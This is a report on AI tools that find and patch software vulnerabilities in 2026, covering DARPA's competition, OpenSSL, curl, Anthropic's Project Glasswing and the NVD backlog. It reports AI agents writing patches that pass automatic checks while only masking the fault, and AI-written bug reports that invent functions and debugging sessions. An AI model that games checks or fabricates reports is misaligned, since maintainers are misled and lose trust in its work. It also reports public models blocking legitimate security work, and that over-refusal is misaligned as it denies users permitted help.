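Team Atlanta describes a patch that stops the crash as only "likely correct". To find out how often such patches are wrong, Zhang and colleagues gave two agents the crashing inputs for all 63 planted flaws. One was an August 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and the other was a simple patching agent from Atlantis. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, and the Atlantis agent's passed for 57. Human reviewers then rejected 20 of the 53 (38%) and 26 of the 57 (46%).

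Some of the rejected patches suppressed the symptom without fixing the underlying mistake. When a program looped forever, for example, the agent capped the number of iterations. Others stopped the crash but changed what the program did. One made an image library miscalculate colours at the edges of pictures, and another made a program alter the links inside archives while unpacking them. A patch to systemd introduced a memory leak.

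The more accurate finalists did better in the competition itself. The organisers rejected 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits'. These rates may include patches that failed in simpler ways, such as not stopping every crash, so they are not strictly comparable with the reviewers' figures. Shellphish had all 11 of its patches accepted. It fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which may have caught incomplete repairs. But 11 is a small number, and the team's strict filter may have let only the easier repairs through. Other accurate teams tested each patch against several crashing inputs or had a language model criticise it.

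Even the organisers' tests could not always show whether a maintainer would accept a patch. In one of the systemd flaws, the program has two ways of tracking where a piece of text starts, and they sometimes disagree. In their notes, the organisers name only one repair that a maintainer would accept, which is to remove the faulty way and rely on the other. They expected an agent to add a length check instead, which would also stop the crash. The planted flaws existed only in the competition's copies of the software, so no maintainer had to decide whether to accept a patch for one. The 43 flaws counted as "patched" are those for which at least one patch satisfied the organisers.

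### The released systems in 2026

All seven teams published their code, and DARPA and its partner agency offered a further $1.4 million in prizes for using the technology in critical software. But *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half a year later, the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. They depended on the competition's cloud set-up, which the organisers had shut down, and Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. But three of the other teams had released versions that could run on a single computer, and a fourth had published instructions for running its system on one.

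*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports that a successor built by FuzzingBrain's developers found 36 of 40 flaws from the final, compared with 14 for the original system and 29 for Team Atlanta, the winner. The comparison favours the new system because its developers built it after the final. Its checking step dismissed 938 of the 1,034 suspicious places the system had listed. Without that step, a maintainer would have faced about ten false alarms for every suspicion worth pursuing. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent not designed for the competition, found 26 of the 40 flaws, close to Team Atlanta's result.

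Chin and colleagues adapted the bug-finding parts of Atlantis to run on one ordinary server. They tested the system on eight open-source projects, some of which had been fuzzed for years, with a limit of one day of computing and $50 in language-model fees per project. The system found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity, for at most $400 in model fees. By publication, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed a fourth, and not yet responded to the other six reports. The system also wrote and automatically tested patches, but the researchers reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to the maintainers.

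## Language models reviewing open-source code: OpenSSL and curl

The organisers of DARPA's final knew where they had planted most of the flaws. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in ordinary software, so a project's maintainers have to judge whatever a language model reports. Two projects that have published a good deal about this work are OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and curl, a data-transfer tool and library with some 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, has blogged about the reports it receives and has changed his mind about them several times.

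### From one flaw in SQLite to twelve in OpenSSL

In 2024, Big Sleep, an agent that Google's Project Zero built with Google DeepMind, found a memory flaw in the database engine SQLite. It was one of the first real flaws found by a language model. SQLite's maintainers fixed it before the faulty code reached an official release. Google then fuzzed the same code and did not find the flaw.

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that OpenAI's o3 model had found a flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. He had first tested o3 on a similar flaw he already knew about. In 100 attempts, o3 identified that flaw 8 times and reported non-existent flaws 28 times, or about 3.5 false reports for each correct one.

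On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL published fixes for twelve vulnerabilities and credited all twelve to employees of AISLE, a security company whose AI system searches code for flaws. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) rates one of the twelve High, one Moderate and ten Low. Some secondary accounts confuse AISLE's finds with Anthropic's.

The High-severity flaw closely resembles the missing check in the invented image library. OpenSSL copied a value from an encrypted message into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it would fit. It did this before verifying the message, so an attacker needed no key. The Moderate flaw was also a missing length check, but it affected a type of file that programs seldom accept from untrusted sources. Most of the Low-severity flaws could only crash a program or required unusual conditions.

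Two of the Low-severity flaws caused no crash, so a fuzzer that watches for crashes would not detect them. OpenSSL's command-line tool ignored everything after the first 16 megabytes of a file when using certain signature methods, but still reported success. One encryption routine could leave the last few bytes of a message unencrypted if a program called it directly in a particular way.

Three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, and one of those came from SSLeay, OpenSSL's predecessor. The newest flaw affected only the two latest release series.

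AISLE's staff choose the system's targets and supervise it. For important projects, they also review its reports and fixes before sending them, though AISLE says this review rarely changes anything. According to OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, AISLE employees wrote or co-wrote five of the twelve fixes, and other developers wrote the rest. OpenSSL's team had to assess every report and decide how severe each flaw was.

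A researcher at another company, Metadust, also found the Moderate flaw and reported it 33 days after AISLE did. OpenSSL published the fix 138 days after AISLE's first report. Two weeks after the release, Jan Lübbe of the firm Pengutronix reported that the High flaw also affected a related type of message missing from the original advisory, which OpenSSL then amended.

### Proposing a flaw, then trying to refute it

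AISLE describes its system only in outline. The system scans and analyses the code, sorts the findings, demonstrates a flaw where necessary, then writes and tests a patch. OpenAnt, an open-source tool from the security firm Knostic, works similarly but stops before writing a patch. In *OpenAnt*, its developers Korda and Evron (2026) report measurements from running it on OpenSSL and seven other projects, most of them web applications.

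OpenAnt starts with static analysis, which lists every function and keeps those that outside input can reach. A language model explores how each one is used and keeps those that look exposed. Another model reads these together with the functions they call and identifies possible flaws. For each flaw, it then reasons through several approaches that an attacker with no special access could try, and records what blocks each one. A flaw that affects only the attacker's own data does not count. For each remaining flaw, a model writes a test meant to trigger it and runs the test in an isolated environment.

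| What remained after each stage | OpenSSL | All eight projects |
|---|---|---|
| All functions | 15,232 | 64,132 |
| Reachable from outside | 390 | 2,281 |
| Judged to be exposed | 49 | 586 |
| Flagged as possible flaws | 28 | 376 |
| Not refuted | 3 | 190 |
| Reproduced by a test | 1 | 144 |

The OpenSSL run cost $443, and all eight runs together cost $1,461. Korda and Evron estimate that the total would have been about $23,700 without the first filter.

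Refutation matters because reports take far more work to review than to produce. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts that each report to curl occupies three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. At the low end of those ranges, a team like curl's would need 42 person-hours to assess the 28 possible flaws in OpenSSL, and four and a half to assess the three that survived refutation. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the security firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a company's application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would have cost $128,000.

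A working test makes a report quicker to check, but OpenAnt's tests are weaker evidence than the "independent validation" Korda and Evron call them, because a model also builds the environment in which each test runs. If that environment differs from how people normally set up the application, the test may succeed against a flaw that real installations don't have. Korda and Evron give no maintainers' verdicts on the 190 findings they call "confirmed". Two workflow-automation tools, Flowise and n8n, account for 77% of those findings, so the totals are weak evidence about mature libraries.

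The filters may also discard real flaws. OpenAnt's hypothetical attacker can act only through a web browser. This makes sense for a web application but not for an encryption library, which may be attacked with a malformed message or file. Korda and Evron don't report recall, because existing datasets contain many kinds of flaw that OpenAnt doesn't look for. However, several of the twelve flaws AISLE found are missing checks on outside input, which are close to what OpenAnt looks for. A fair test would be to run OpenAnt on the version of OpenSSL from before the January fixes and record the stage at which it missed or discarded any of the twelve.

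### curl's bug bounty and the invented reports

From April 2019, curl offered a bug bounty, a reward for reporting vulnerabilities. It paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one. Of the first 477 reports, 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs and 65% described neither. The worthless reports did little harm at that time because the team could usually dismiss them within minutes.

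In 2025 the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. That July, Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of the year's submissions were "AI slop", machine-written reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist. One that he shows in his talks named a nonexistent function and included a made-up debugging session for a crash that never happened. These reports looked professional, so they took longer to dismiss. As Stenberg had put it a year earlier, "The better crap we get, the worse the problem gets." The security team had seven members, some of whom might have three hours a week for curl, and one such report could take up all of that time.

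Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. He blamed the slop, a decline in human reports, and reporters who would rather exaggerate a flaw than help fix it. He also suspected that the money was attracting bad reports. Money can't be the whole explanation, because reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen. Stenberg rejected charging reporters a refundable fee, because international payments are a burden and a fee would put off some people with real findings.

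Language models were also finding real flaws in curl during this period. In the posts leading up to *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg credits AI tools, mainly those of AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, with 200 to 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026. Probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), he attributes AISLE's success to accurate findings "backed up by a team of skilled humans".

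### From invented flaws to too many real ones

The flood of reports subsided in February and resumed in March, but the new reports were much better. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that invented reports have been "practically gone" since the spring, even though all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI. Better models probably explain much of the improvement, but curl had also dropped its rewards and twice changed its reporting platform, so the causes are hard to separate.

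The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities recovered to 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post Stenberg wrote in April. Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*, quotes Stenberg as saying that by late May reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share that were vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 in total | 15% |
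| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| Spring 2026 | more than 1 a day by May | 15% to 16% in April |
| Late October 2026 | about 10 a day | not given |

A good report takes more work than a bad one because the team has to understand it, decide whether the bug is a vulnerability and agree on its severity. This can take days, although the fix is usually quick. In July 2026 the maintainers accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts, so that they could rest. The October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities after a six-week cycle, whereas a few years earlier curl had averaged about twelve a year. The figure of ten reports a day comes from Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026.

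Two days later curl stopped keeping most vulnerabilities secret. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes the new rule: reporters must post flaws of low or medium severity in the public bug tracker, and only high and critical ones stay private. The maintainers no longer had time to handle reports in private, as coordinated disclosure requires. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. He concedes that attackers get slightly longer to use a flaw before users have the fix, but sees no way to avoid this.

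Then, in November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers' verdicts, which Stenberg (2026) gives in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, were:

- 5 vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 ordinary bugs
- 3 that were not bugs
- 1 that was completely wrong, whose suggested fix would have introduced the very flaw it warned about

The service's precision was therefore 91% for bugs but 11% for vulnerabilities. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Many reports described problems that no user had run into. He may withdraw curl from the service if its findings remain this trivial.

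### What a count of credited vulnerabilities measures

By October 2026 AISLE had been credited with 35 CVEs in curl, more than any other group or person. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, argues that such credits are unusually strong evidence because the maintainers, not the company, decide what deserves a CVE. The credits do show that AISLE's system finds real flaws that years of fuzzing and auditing had missed. But they leave out how many of its reports were wrong, how many flaws it missed and what the search cost, and AISLE has not published full figures for any of these.

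Fort writes that AISLE sent curl 29 reports in late August, and that within days the maintainers had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. He does not say what became of the other 23. In September AISLE sent 160 more findings, this time labelled as ordinary bugs, and Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of September 25, 2026 describes most of them as genuine. Sorting bugs from vulnerabilities before sending them saves the maintainers some of their hardest work, but a count of CVEs does not measure this.

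Fort's title refers to tools from OpenAI and Anthropic having nothing left to report just before AISLE's August search. He scores the result as "six to zero". But curl had been using those tools for months, so the zero leaves out whatever they had found earlier. In September, Anthropic's scanner found a flaw rated High, one of curl's worst in a long time, that AISLE's August reports had evidently not included.

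The overlap between tools could give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose one tool finds 20 flaws and another, searching independently, finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second tool has found half of the first tool's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which makes 30 in total. If only two were the same, the estimate would be 150. Tools built on similar models tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. The method also requires each tool's complete list of findings, including the duplicates that nobody gets credit for.

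The number of CVEs also depends on which bugs a project counts as vulnerabilities. After curl refused a CVE for a bug involving a hostname that the internet's naming system does not allow, the reporter appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June 2026 before agreeing with it. Stenberg has considered dismissing every low-severity flaw, but someone else could then issue the CVEs. He objects to needless CVEs because each one creates work for security teams around the world. Curl is now gradually raising its threshold for "low" severity, so a tool that kept finding the same kinds of flaw would get fewer CVEs.

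## Restricted access to a stronger model: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic's researchers had given the model a virtual machine with ordinary debugging and fuzzing tools and no special instructions. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for decades, in projects that developers had fuzzed for years. Any paying customer could use Opus 4.6. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave access only to selected defenders.

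### The April announcement

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, not one built for security work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, the model found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. These included flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic described three examples that maintainers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without exposing the problem. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

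Anthropic expected similar models to soon reach people who would misuse them, and it did not yet have safeguards that could block Mythos Preview's most dangerous output. It therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

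### Wider access from June to October

On 22 May, in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

In June Anthropic gave access to another 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also gained access. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Everpure's *Anthropic Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos and Fable 5* describes as the first public model of the same class, with additional safeguards. In August business customers could start scanning their own code with a newer version, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Bringing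 the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security.

In October, Anthropic introduced new access rules and launched OSS Scanner, the free service that later sent the curl project 45 reports in one email. At the launch, the company conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

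### Candidates, reports, fixes and CVE records

Anthropic publishes detailed counts only for the open-source projects it scans itself. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that these counts exclude what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around "legit" cyber use*, a commentary by claudenews (2026), says Anthropic reported 129,000 verified findings by partners, but outsiders cannot check that figure.

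For open-source software, Anthropic keeps a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted its first figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 | 6,009 |
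| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is anything a model has flagged. Six outside security firms do almost all the reviewing, and by November they had covered 17% of the candidates. Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% applies only to the reviewed candidates. Anthropic counts a real bug as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it, so the rate is closer to the share of OSS Scanner's reports that curl accepted as bugs than to the far smaller share it accepted as vulnerabilities.

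The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic says it has lacked the capacity to report many of the flaws it knows to be real.

The security firm VulnCheck gives a much lower number of fixes. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts 217, only 15 more than in September. He took these numbers from Anthropic's ledger, which lists individual findings with a status for each. The dashboard counts every patch that Anthropic knows of, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patches in September, so its count rose by 208 to 629 over the same two months. The ledger evidently lags behind or uses a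 narrower definition, and 629 is the better estimate.

VulnCheck attributes 442 CVE records to Anthropic by 9 November 2026, about 0.5% of the year's total, while Anthropic counts 230, along with 503 GitHub advisories. Garrity searches CVE records, GitHub advisories, Linux kernel changes and the ledger for anything credited to Anthropic, whether or not it came from Glasswing. In April, VulnCheck had found 40 records credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which mentioned Glasswing. Neither total measures fixes, because maintainers often release a patch without requesting a CVE, and a flaw can have a CVE before it has a patch.

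The model also overrates severity. In May, reviewers agreed with its high or critical rating for 62% of the findings they checked. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Some findings were clearly serious. A flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, would have let an attacker run a fake banking website that looked genuine.

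### The case for a head start

Anthropic's argument for giving defenders the model first depends on four premises:

1. Attackers with a similar model would find many of the same flaws.
2. Defenders can fix those flaws before attackers get such a model.
3. Until then, attackers cannot get Anthropic's model or an equally good one.
4. The fixes leave attackers with noticeably fewer flaws to use.

Defenders have both a head start and a reason to hurry only if attackers don't yet have an equally good model but will eventually get one.

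### Rediscovery

Two studies from 2017 measured how often different people find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report by Ablon and Bogart, examined 207 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret, and found that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, phones and OpenSSL, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are rediscovered within a year.

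RAND's figure is probably too low, since it leaves out anyone who found a flaw and told nobody. The higher estimate comes from popular software that many people search at once. If rediscovery happens at a steady rate, the two studies imply a chance of about 1% to 5% that someone else will find a given flaw during a 90-day disclosure period, which would give little reason to rush.

Both studies predate language models, and tools built on similar models tend to find the same flaws. In Anthropic's ledger, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

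The ledger also marks about 1,650 findings as duplicates. VulnCheck calculates this as 4.4% of all candidates, but only the 7,349 findings in the ledger can carry the label, so the share is 22%. This share is not a rediscovery rate. The ledger marked two duplicates in September, so Anthropic probably relabelled a large batch at once, and some of the duplicates may be flaws that its own models found twice.

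The premise is more plausible than it was in 2017. The share of vulnerabilities found by one model that a different model also finds independently would settle the question, but no one has published that figure.

### Fixing the flaws in time

By 2 November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many reports were recent, but even if all 629 patches had been for the 1,596 findings reported by 22 May, about 60% of those findings would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of those findings were surely false positives, and Anthropic thinks it misses patches that maintainers release without an advisory.

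In May, Anthropic said high or critical flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can include only flaws already patched, so it excludes the slowest cases. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Companies fixing their own code did much better. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used the public model Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to the fact that volunteers maintain most open-source projects and have to go through coordinated disclosure. Money also helps, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Hendrix and Faler also link several outages in November to the rush to patch, but note that Linux creator Linus Torvalds sees signs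 that the surge in patches has peaked.

A patch also has to reach users. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites VulnCheck figures showing that, among vulnerabilities attackers exploited, the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The second premise therefore holds reasonably well for large companies with their own security staff, but poorly for the volunteer projects whose code those companies also use.

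### Keeping the model restricted

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview itself restricted, but nine weeks after announcing it, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class. From then on, protection against misuse depended on Fable 5's safeguards. When Anthropic announced the June expansion, it had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. Either Anthropic improved its safeguards very quickly or it accepted weaker ones than it had first wanted.

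The premise also depends on other developers, whom Anthropic does not control. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*, Anthropic said in June that comparable models could become more common within six to twelve months, which would give defenders until some time between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic's backlog was growing. Between 22 May and 2 November, its models added about 91 candidate vulnerabilities a day, while Anthropic sent about 21 reports and learned of about three patches a day.

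### Whether the stock of flaws shrinks

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2005) tested whether people found fewer vulnerabilities in an operating system as it aged, and saw no clear decline. He argued that if a system has too many vulnerabilities to exhaust, fixing one barely reduces an attacker's options, while attackers can learn from the published fix how to break into every machine whose owner has not installed it.

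Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) had a more hopeful result. It studied OpenBSD over seven and a half years and found that reports of flaws in the oldest code did become rarer. The decline was slow, and the median lifetime of those flaws was at least 2.6 years. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found was already about seven years old when the paper was published, and it remained in the code for another twenty years.

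The total number of flaws also affects the first premise. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and defenders fix 60 of them. An attacker who would have found ten of the original 100 can now expect to find only four. If the program had 1,000 flaws, the same 60 repairs would remove, on average, fewer than one of the attacker's ten. In practice, attackers and defenders both tend to find the easiest flaws first, so repairs help more than this calculation suggests.

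The stock of flaws that matters is the one current tools can find, and it grows as tools improve. Logic bugs are one kind of flaw that better tools can add to it. A program with a logic bug breaks one of its own rules but does not crash, like the invented web shop. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports tests of four ways to find such bugs with language models.

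*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to rediscover 21 known bugs in the database SQLite and in three libraries that decode images or compress data. The model received the unfixed code and had three attempts at each bug, with up to 1,000 test inputs per attempt. A bug counted as found if an input made the unfixed and fixed versions behave differently. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to obey.

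| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model reasons informally about whether the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| A fuzzer, with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which works out what inputs lead to each path through the code | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 the model had spotted |

The model was good at finding violations of a rule but less good at working out the rule itself. The scoring was generous because an input could succeed by luck, though the fuzzer's results suggest that luck was rarely enough. The scoring also required the fixed version of the code, which does not exist for an unknown bug, so somebody has to decide whether a strange output is wrong.

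When agents reviewed the code without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models may have memorized some of these bugs from their training data. But in separate tests, Anthropic's researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, part of the Linux kernel and the hardware security project Caliptra, and memorization cannot explain those finds. A project that has fixed everything one model can find may therefore have a new backlog of bugs when the next model comes out.

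Proof could shrink the stock of flaws more permanently. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A proof that no picture file can make the invented caption routine write outside its reserved memory would rule out every flaw of that kind in the routine, including undiscovered ones. The routine could still have other kinds of flaws that nobody had thought to specify.

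### Objections and Anthropic's replies

Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2017 rediscovery study, thinks the press repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. There is some evidence against this view. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, but these tested the ability to carry out attacks with many steps, which is a different skill from finding flaws. Mozilla's numbers rose more than tenfold, but Mozilla compared two different versions of Firefox.

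Schneier's claim is better supported if he means that other tools could already find serious flaws. AISLE reported its twelve OpenSSL vulnerabilities before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Anthropic acknowledges that public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities. In *Will It Mythos?* (2026), the developer who writes the blog I've done some things tested whether other models could find, unaided, nine bugs that Mythos had found. He first checked that Opus 4.7 could understand each bug when shown where it was. This excludes any bug that only Mythos could understand, so the test is likely to overstate the other models' ability.

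He also suspects that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was too expensive to run for everyone. The price after the free credits, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, would fit that explanation, but it doesn't rule out the official one. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's reasons in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

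Schneier also complains that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust. Anthropic replies that publishing them before users have installed the patches would put those users at risk. To allow later checking, it publishes a ledger with a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The hash is a short code computed from the finding's full description. Once the description is public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. A matching hash does not show that the flaw is real. It is also weak evidence of when Anthropic found the flaw, because the dates come from Anthropic's own records and Anthropic updates the ledger in large, infrequent batches.

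VulnCheck doubts that the flaws were ever very dangerous, since it knows of attacks on only two of the 442. If attackers had exploited them at the same rate as all 2026 vulnerabilities, about 1.4%, the number would be about six. But the number could also be low because the head start worked, and defenders fixed most of the flaws before attackers learned of them. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning service, notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

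Selecting defenders also leaves others out. A hospital that was not a partner still benefits when someone fixes the Linux kernel, if it installs the update, but nobody scans the booking system its own staff wrote. Anthropic has responded by widening the programme, and in October it opened applications to individuals. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces free scans for open-source projects. The scans give small projects access to the strongest models, but many of the reports arrive without outside review, so volunteers have to check them.

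### Access rules for cyber work

Since October 2026, access to Anthropic's models for security work has depended on who the user is as well as the request. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that its public models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, block most cyber work. Vetted users can apply for one of three tiers with looser limits (Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access). All three include Mythos models, and Project Glasswing members move to Specialized Access.

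Organisations that use Anthropic's API or its Enterprise plan can apply for any tier. Anthropic limits independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug-bounty hunters to Defense Access, which now lets volunteer maintainers get a Mythos model.

Some requests remain blocked for everyone. The security company Cycode, which joined the programme, lists ransomware development and mass data theft among them. Verification unlocks activities with a clear defensive use, such as exploiting a vulnerability to prove it is real. The rules in force in July required verified users to let Anthropic retain their data. The October rules keep this requirement, with some exceptions, so that Anthropic can look for misuse. Security teams that handle confidential code may find the requirement hard to accept.

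OpenAI likewise restricts cybersecurity work and lets users apply to have the limits adjusted, according to the database company Materialize. In Materialize's *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, a developer complains that these limits also stop people looking for bugs in their own software. Anthropic says it is working to reduce such mistaken blocks.

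## A public database under load: the US National Vulnerability Database

Defenders usually learn of a flaw from its CVE record, whether a person or a model found it. In 2026 the number of new records more than doubled, and the US agency that adds details to them stopped trying to cover them all.

### Who writes a CVE record

The CVE programme began in 1999 and is run by the non-profit MITRE Corporation, with sponsorship from CISA. According to NIST, MITRE shares the assigning of identifiers with CVE Numbering Authorities, an international group of vendors and researchers. Microsoft, Apple and OpenSSL are numbering authorities, so the first account of a flaw often comes from the maker of the affected product.

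The NVD, which NIST runs, copies each vulnerability record within about an hour of publication. Contract analysts then add a severity score, the weakness type and the affected products. They also collect references, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

CVE-2026-1731, for example, is a flaw in two BeyondTrust products for controlling computers remotely. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found it, as Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports. This is how the fields apply to it:

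| Field | For CVE-2026-1731 | If the field is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A year and a serial number | Tools cannot tell whether two alerts concern the same flaw |
| Description | Attackers can run operating-system commands without logging in | Analysts and models have little to work from |
| Weakness type | Command injection: the program passes outside input to the operating system as a command | Statistics and training sets for this type of flaw omit it |
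| Severity (CVSS) | A score, which is higher because attackers need no login | A rule such as "fix everything above 9.0 within a week" skips it |
| Affected products | Standard names and version numbers for Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access | Scanners do not match it to installed software |
| References | Links to the vendor's advisory and fix | Tools that look for the patch have nowhere to start |
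| Known exploited | In CISA's catalog since 13 February 2026 | Software that tracks repair deadlines sets none |

An empty product field probably does the most damage, because nobody notices it. A scanner compares the software on a network with the product names in the database. If a record has no product names, the scanner reports nothing, just as it would for a safe machine.

Analysts also spend most of their time filling in this field. Each product needs a standard name from a dictionary that NIST maintains. Even large vendors have struggled with the format, so NVD analysts have to redo their entries. CISA's own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, stopped supplying product names in December 2024, partly because adding them took so long. Databases that list flaws by software package avoid some of this work.

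### How the backlog began

Enrichment almost stopped in February 2024, when NIST's contract for it lapsed. NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor could not bid again, because the contract was reserved for small businesses and a larger company had bought the contractor. CISA had also ended its funding, which had provided about half of the NVD's budget the year before. A new contract began in May, but NIST had no fully trained team until November.

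NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General calculates that NIST would have had to process about 6,200 records a month to do so. By the end of 2025, NIST had never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and the backlog had grown from 13,000 to over 27,000.

NIST's legal office objected that the evaluation ignored a surge of CVEs that came with the rise of AI. This surge does little to explain how the backlog began. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 2,779 new records in February 2024, fewer than the NVD later handled in an average month. The objection is stronger for 2026, when the CVE programme published 17,223 records in November alone.

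### What changed on 15 April 2026

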